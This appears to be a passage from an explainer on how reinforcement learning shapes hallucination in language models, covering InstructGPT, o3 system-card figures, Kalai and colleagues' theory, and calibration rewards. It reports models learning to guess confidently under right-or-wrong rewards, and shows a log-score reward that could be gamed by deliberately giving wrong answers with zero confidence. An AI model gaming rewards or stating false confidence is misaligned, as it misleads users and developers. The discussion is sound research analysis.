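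RL still has practical advantages. Kang and colleagues point out that relabeling is simple for short answers but laborious for long ones, where someone has to remove the unfamiliar claims and keep the rest. Becker and colleagues' automatic rewriting reduces this work but still requires checking what the model can recall. RL also measures the model as it changes. Wei and colleagues found that adding their fixed labels of known and unknown questions to the reward of 1, 0 and −1 didn't improve the results, and they suggest that the labels had gone out of date during training. A supervised method could avoid this by sampling the model again and writing new labels after every round, but it would then be doing much of what RL does, including generating all the samples.

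## What reinforcement learning has done to hallucination in practice

In small controlled experiments, reinforcement learning (RL) taught models to abstain when the reward favored abstaining. Developers of commercial models have mostly used other rewards, and the effect on hallucination has been mixed.

### The InstructGPT objection

The oldest evidence is the InstructGPT chart that a reader of Goldberg's essay cited against the argument. It comes from a paper that Schulman himself co-wrote, and it compares models that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with models that also went through RL. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that introduced InstructGPT, gives the figures:

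| | GPT-3 | SFT alone | InstructGPT (SFT and RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

On closed-domain tasks, where the model works from a supplied text, the RL models made things up more than twice as often as the SFT models. Huyen (2023), in a long explanation of how ChatGPT works, concluded that RL had made hallucination worse, although the contractors still preferred the RL models overall. (The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT instead of 17.2%. Ouyang and colleagues trained two RL versions, one of which kept practicing on pretraining text, and the two figures may come from different versions.)

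But the chart compares the RL models with SFT models they weren't trained from. The SFT models in the chart had up to 16 passes through the demonstrations, while Ouyang and colleagues started the RL models from a separate round of SFT that lasted only two passes and included some pretraining text. Some of the gap could therefore come from the extra passes, and the chart can't show how much.

The chart combines three model sizes, as OpenAI notes in its caption, and another reader replied that this makes it misleading. The reader said the appendix shows SFT ahead only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and only by a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with SFT's combined lead of 9.4 percentage points. If each size contributed the same number of answers and SFT had no advantage at the two smaller sizes, its lead at the largest would have to be at least 28 points.

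The model sizes probably didn't contribute equally, though. Ouyang and colleagues used the largest SFT model as the baseline for their comparisons, so contractors probably rated many more answers from it than from the smaller SFT models. If larger models make things up less often, this imbalance would make SFT look better than it was. The reader was right to distrust the combined figures, but they don't show that the SFT advantage was small.

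The contractors' instructions suggest a simpler reason why RL might do badly on this measure. OpenAI asked them to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward therefore favored helpful answers, and a summary with a plausible extra detail may well seem more helpful than one without it.

TruthfulQA comes closer to the questions Goldberg had in mind, because the model answers from memory. It has 817 short questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The paper's appendix gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with other trained models as judges. The prompt contained six worked examples:

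| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| SFT alone | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| RL | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| RL with pretraining text mixed in | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |

The SFT model made far fewer false statements than GPT-3, but nearly all of that improvement came from true answers that gave no information. This is almost the opposite of a guessing habit. The model may have copied cautious answers that the contractors wrote to questions of this kind.

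The RL models were more truthful and more informative. The RL stage used about 31,000 prompts without written answers, so the models had presumably learned most of these facts earlier. This gives some support to Schulman's idea that RL can help a model use knowledge it already has. However, TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives the true answer instead of repeating a familiar myth. Neither this test nor the closed-domain measure shows what a model does when it has never learned the answer.

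The ranking also depends on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the RL model with pretraining text made false statements in 39.0% of its answers, compared with 14.8% for SFT. When they kept the instruction but removed the worked examples, the order reversed, with 18.5% for the RL model and 33.5% for SFT.

### What the reward model was measuring

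Schulman had never claimed that OpenAI's reward was good enough to remove hallucination. In his talk on proxy objectives at ICML, a machine learning conference, he explained that developers often can't compute what they really want, so they optimize an approximation that is valid within some range. RL from human feedback chains several approximations together, and each one can widen the gap between the desired result and the actual one.

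The InstructGPT paper documents several of these steps. For most comparisons, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment, although two contractors would have disagreed on about 27% of them. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. This avoids some bad judgments, but it also removes from the training data some of the questions on which a confident falsehood is hardest to spot.

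Schulman's complaint that rankings don't show how much better one answer is than another also applies here. Huyen explains that contractors scored each answer from 1 to 7 and also ranked them, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the ranks. The training therefore left out the scores, which showed at least roughly how much better one answer was than another.

The reward model was then trained to predict these rankings. It agreed with contractors like those who had supplied its data 72.4% of the time, and with a held-out group 69.6% of the time. It had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored a model with 175 billion, because training a larger one was sometimes unstable. A reward model of this size probably stores fewer facts than the model it scores. It can learn that contractors like specific, well-organized answers, but it often can't check whether a date is right.

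OpenAI told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is because its reward model learned from the contractors' ratings to favor hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately, and then listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball. It had learned to hedge more, but had not learned when to hedge, as Schulman hoped RL would teach models to do.

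More training doesn't necessarily fix such errors. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on learning from human feedback, describes the usual pattern, in which optimizing the reward model's score first improves performance on the true objective and then worsens it. A developer who sees hallucination fall early in RL can't assume it will keep falling.

Schulman also thought that training on human approval could hold back a model that knew more than its raters. According to The Decoder, he said that good reasoning about the future sometimes leads to conclusions that seem unconvincing at first, so rewarding a model for sounding right could discourage such conclusions. He suggested using other AI models in training, partly because people were struggling to keep up with the models they were rating.

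### Checking answers automatically

Much recent RL uses verifiable rewards, meaning that a program compares the model's final answer with a reference. *RL-ARC* (2026), a paper on calibrating reasoning models, describes the standard reward as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The model therefore can't earn a higher reward by using a confident tone to persuade a rater.

Admitting ignorance earns no more reward than a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing, however low its confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this a key limitation of the method. Wei and colleagues found that abstention soon fell almost to zero during training with a reward that treated abstentions as errors.

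Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied the same problem with math questions that can't be answered because they are ambiguous or leave out essential information. They found that standard RL could cut a model's refusal rate by more than 80%, with the model confidently inventing answers instead.

Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost caution, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. This makes sense, since a model that sees only solvable problems never learns that refusing can be correct. But the defect in an unanswerable problem is visible in its text. Learning to notice missing information would help Gao's model, which should have asked a question first, though it wouldn't necessarily help a model recognize that it has never learned somebody's birthday.

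### o3 and o4-mini

The best-known case of a commercial model hallucinating more than its predecessor is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI (2025) released it with a smaller model, o4-mini, and a system card, which reports the results of a model's safety tests. Both models, like their predecessor o1, were trained with large-scale RL on their written reasoning.

OpenAI tested the three models on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The card gives the rates of right answers and hallucinations. The last two columns here are calculated from them:

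| Test and model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

The calculation assumes that both published rates are shares of all the questions. OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly, but shares of the attempted answers would add up to 100% in every row, and the rates for o1 on PersonQA add up to 63%. "Neither" presumably consists mostly of abstentions.

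On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, which was the focus of headlines in 2025. The table shows that o3 also got more questions right, because it answered many that o1 had left unanswered. It answered an additional 29 percentage points of the questions, of which 12 points were right (about 41%) and 17 were wrong. On SimpleQA, only about 2 of the 9 additional points were right. The newer model behaved roughly as if it had a lower threshold for answering, which a right-or-wrong reward would encourage.

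OpenAI's explanation is similar but doesn't mention the reward. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones, and said that finding the cause would take more research. For o4-mini, it suggested that smaller models know less about the world and therefore hallucinate more. This would explain the low share of right answers, but a model that knows less could also abstain more, and o4-mini left fewer questions unanswered than o1 on both tests.

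The case is limited evidence against RL because OpenAI used RL for both o1 and o3, so comparing them doesn't show how RL differs from imitation. PersonQA is also OpenAI's own test. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviewed the card on his blog, could find no further details about the test and doubted that the increase deserved dozens of headlines. Still, after large-scale RL, o3 answered almost every question and got half of them wrong. This rules out a simple version of Goldberg's claim, in which RL removes made-up answers because they score badly in the long run.

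### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, offer an explanation of hallucination that doesn't depend on SFT. They argue that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that these errors survive because the usual tests reward guessing.

The first half of their argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Someone builds a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can take this test by labeling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Call its misclassification rate $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$. The rate at which the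 model itself generates errors then satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the training distribution and the model produce a statement with a probability above $1/|E|$.

The proof adds up the two kinds of mistakes the model can make on the test. First, the model can label an error valid. Every such error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates these errors at least as often as they come up among the random ones. Second, it can label a valid statement an error. If the model is calibrated, these rejected statements are about as common in the training distribution as low-probability statements are in the model's output. That low-probability output must consist mostly of errors, because valid statements with a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each have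 a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$.

Suppose the training text contains no information about the birthdays of a certain group of people, and people who write about birthdays always give a date. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and no method can distinguish the right date from a wrong one better than a coin flip, so $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is one half. The bound then implies that a calibrated model errs about 99% of the time when it writes about these birthdays.

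Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such facts are. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many items have appeared only once, many others probably haven't appeared at all. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from this estimate. One of them shrinks as the training set grows, and would be about 12 percentage points with a million examples and about 1.5 with a hundred million.

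This diagnosis overlaps with the argument about better-informed demonstrators. In the model of arbitrary facts behind the 20% estimate, the writers of the training text know the birthdays, but the language model lacks that information and has to state dates as often as they do to imitate them well. This is the hidden-information derivation applied to pretraining, which Gao had included from the start. The mathematics also covers fine-tuning, and Kalai and colleagues note that a training set of error-free dialogues, as in distillation, fits their assumptions.

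They disagree more seriously with Schulman and Goldberg about which stage of training introduces hallucination. If a pretrained model already makes up birthdays, SFT doesn't need to teach it to. Kang and colleagues' pretrained model did guess, which supports this view. But Kang and colleagues also changed how a model responds to unfamiliar questions by changing only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, so pretraining can't fully explain how a finished chatbot behaves. SFT can leave the tendency to guess in place, strengthen it or replace it, depending on the answers in the data.

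Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that are not caused by hidden information. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, although the whole word was in the prompt. The model receives the word as pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1 gets it right by spelling the word out first. Other errors come from false statements in the training text, including common misconceptions like the myths in TruthfulQA. Post-training has made models repeat such myths less often.

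A pretrained model has to make these errors only if it stays close to the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of answers and a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be a poor model of human writing. Post-training can move a model in this direction, and in the second half of their argument they try to explain why it hasn't moved models further.

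### Tests that reward guessing

Their answer is that developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks, and most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Of the ten they examined, nine grade answers simply as right or wrong, and the tenth, WildBench, uses a scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several use a language model as the grader, and it sometimes accepts a wrong answer. They think adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests still penalize caution.

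"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the main tests. Each question would state a confidence target $t$ and score 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Because the question states the target, a single model could be best at every target by adjusting how readily it answers. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model can be better for some purposes and a bold one for others, and developers have no agreed way to choose between them.

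The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On PersonQA, o3 is more accurate than o1, at 59% to 47%. If each hallucination subtracted as much as a correct answer added, o1 would lead by 31 points to 26. Neither model was told of such a penalty during the test, so this isn't the experiment Kalai and colleagues propose.

The survey of benchmarks shows that an incentive exists. It doesn't show that laboratories train their models in response to it, since benchmarks measure finished models. But when developers train with the right-or-wrong reward that *RL-ARC* calls standard, the reward applies the same rule as the benchmarks.

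### Paying for abstention or for honest confidence

A developer can change the reward without waiting for the benchmarks to change. Wei and colleagues scored a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They trained with GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. An abstention scores below that average only when the group has more right answers than wrong ones, so the 50% threshold applies to each group separately. During training, abstention became more common in the groups where it was the better choice and less common in the others.

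A model that abstains when it is unsure also withholds some guesses that would have been right. Whether abstaining is better depends on how the model is used. A student revising for a quiz might accept more wrong answers to get more right ones, but a pharmacist probably wouldn't.

An alternative is to keep the answer and attach a confidence to it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues at MIT, introduced a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. After reasoning, the model gives an answer and a number $q$ between 0 and 1 for how confident it is. The reward is

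$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works out, a right answer with full confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward simplifies to

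$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model therefore does best by stating $q = p$, its true chance of being right, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward is also higher when a model's stated confidence separates the questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half its questions and a 10% chance on the rest. If it states 0.5 every time, it is calibrated on average and its expected reward is 0.25 per question. If it states 0.9 on the first half and 0.1 on the second, its expected reward is 0.41. To get the higher reward, the model needs a usable internal signal of which group a question belongs to.

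The three kinds of reward favor different behavior on the same question:

| Chance that the best guess is right | Reward of 1 or 0 | Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Answers flatly | Abstains | Answers, stating 5% |
| 40% | Answers flatly | Abstains | Answers, stating 40% |
| 90% | Answers flatly | Answers flatly | Answers, stating 90% |

RLCR thus never favors abstaining. It turns false answers stated as fact into hedged ones, which don't count as hallucinations. It also lets whoever deploys the model decide, after training, how confident the model must be for an answer to be shown. With the same model, a medical service could hide every answer below 95% confidence and a trivia game could show every answer.

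The Brier score works here partly because it is bounded, which limits the penalty for a very bad forecast. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty has no limit. If the reward were $c$ plus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19. It could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. This strategy would give a higher average reward whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

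*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that, across several data sets, ordinary RL made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it and kept accuracy high, including on types of questions absent from training. RLCR also outperformed a separate classifier trained afterwards to assign confidence. This supports Gao's early suggestion that RL could push a model towards calibration, but only when the reward scores confidence. *RL-ARC* extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning, to try to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

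All these methods need a reference answer to check against, and each confidence figure applies to a whole answer. Schulman was worried about long answers that are mostly right. If such an answer contained twenty claims and ended with a single confidence figure of 80%, the reader wouldn't know which four claims to doubt.

### What a laboratory's error rate leaves open

Developers rarely change only the reward. According to the o3 system card, the training data came from public websites, business partners, users and contractors, and the training process included both safety policies and large-scale RL. The model can also browse the web and run code. The card doesn't describe how the data or the rewards changed after o1. The data, the training process and the tools could each have affected how often o3 made things up.

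A lower hallucination rate for o3 would have been just as hard to interpret. A laboratory can lower the rate by removing unfamiliar facts from the SFT data, by rewarding abstention in RL, or by giving the model a search engine, which puts the missing facts into the prompt. All three could produce the same figure on PersonQA, but only the second would show that RL reduces guessing. The figures in the o3 card also date from April 2025, and OpenAI now marks the card as describing a system no longer in production, so they can't be used to describe the models that have replaced it.

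A fair test would train copies of one SFT model with different rewards, switch off search, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Wei and colleagues came close to this with small models. For a large commercial model, the nearest published comparison is OpenAI's pair of charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts show that the pretrained model was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions than the model after RL. But the only possible answers were A, B, C and D, so the charts can't show whether RL made GPT-4 more or less willing to say that it didn't know.
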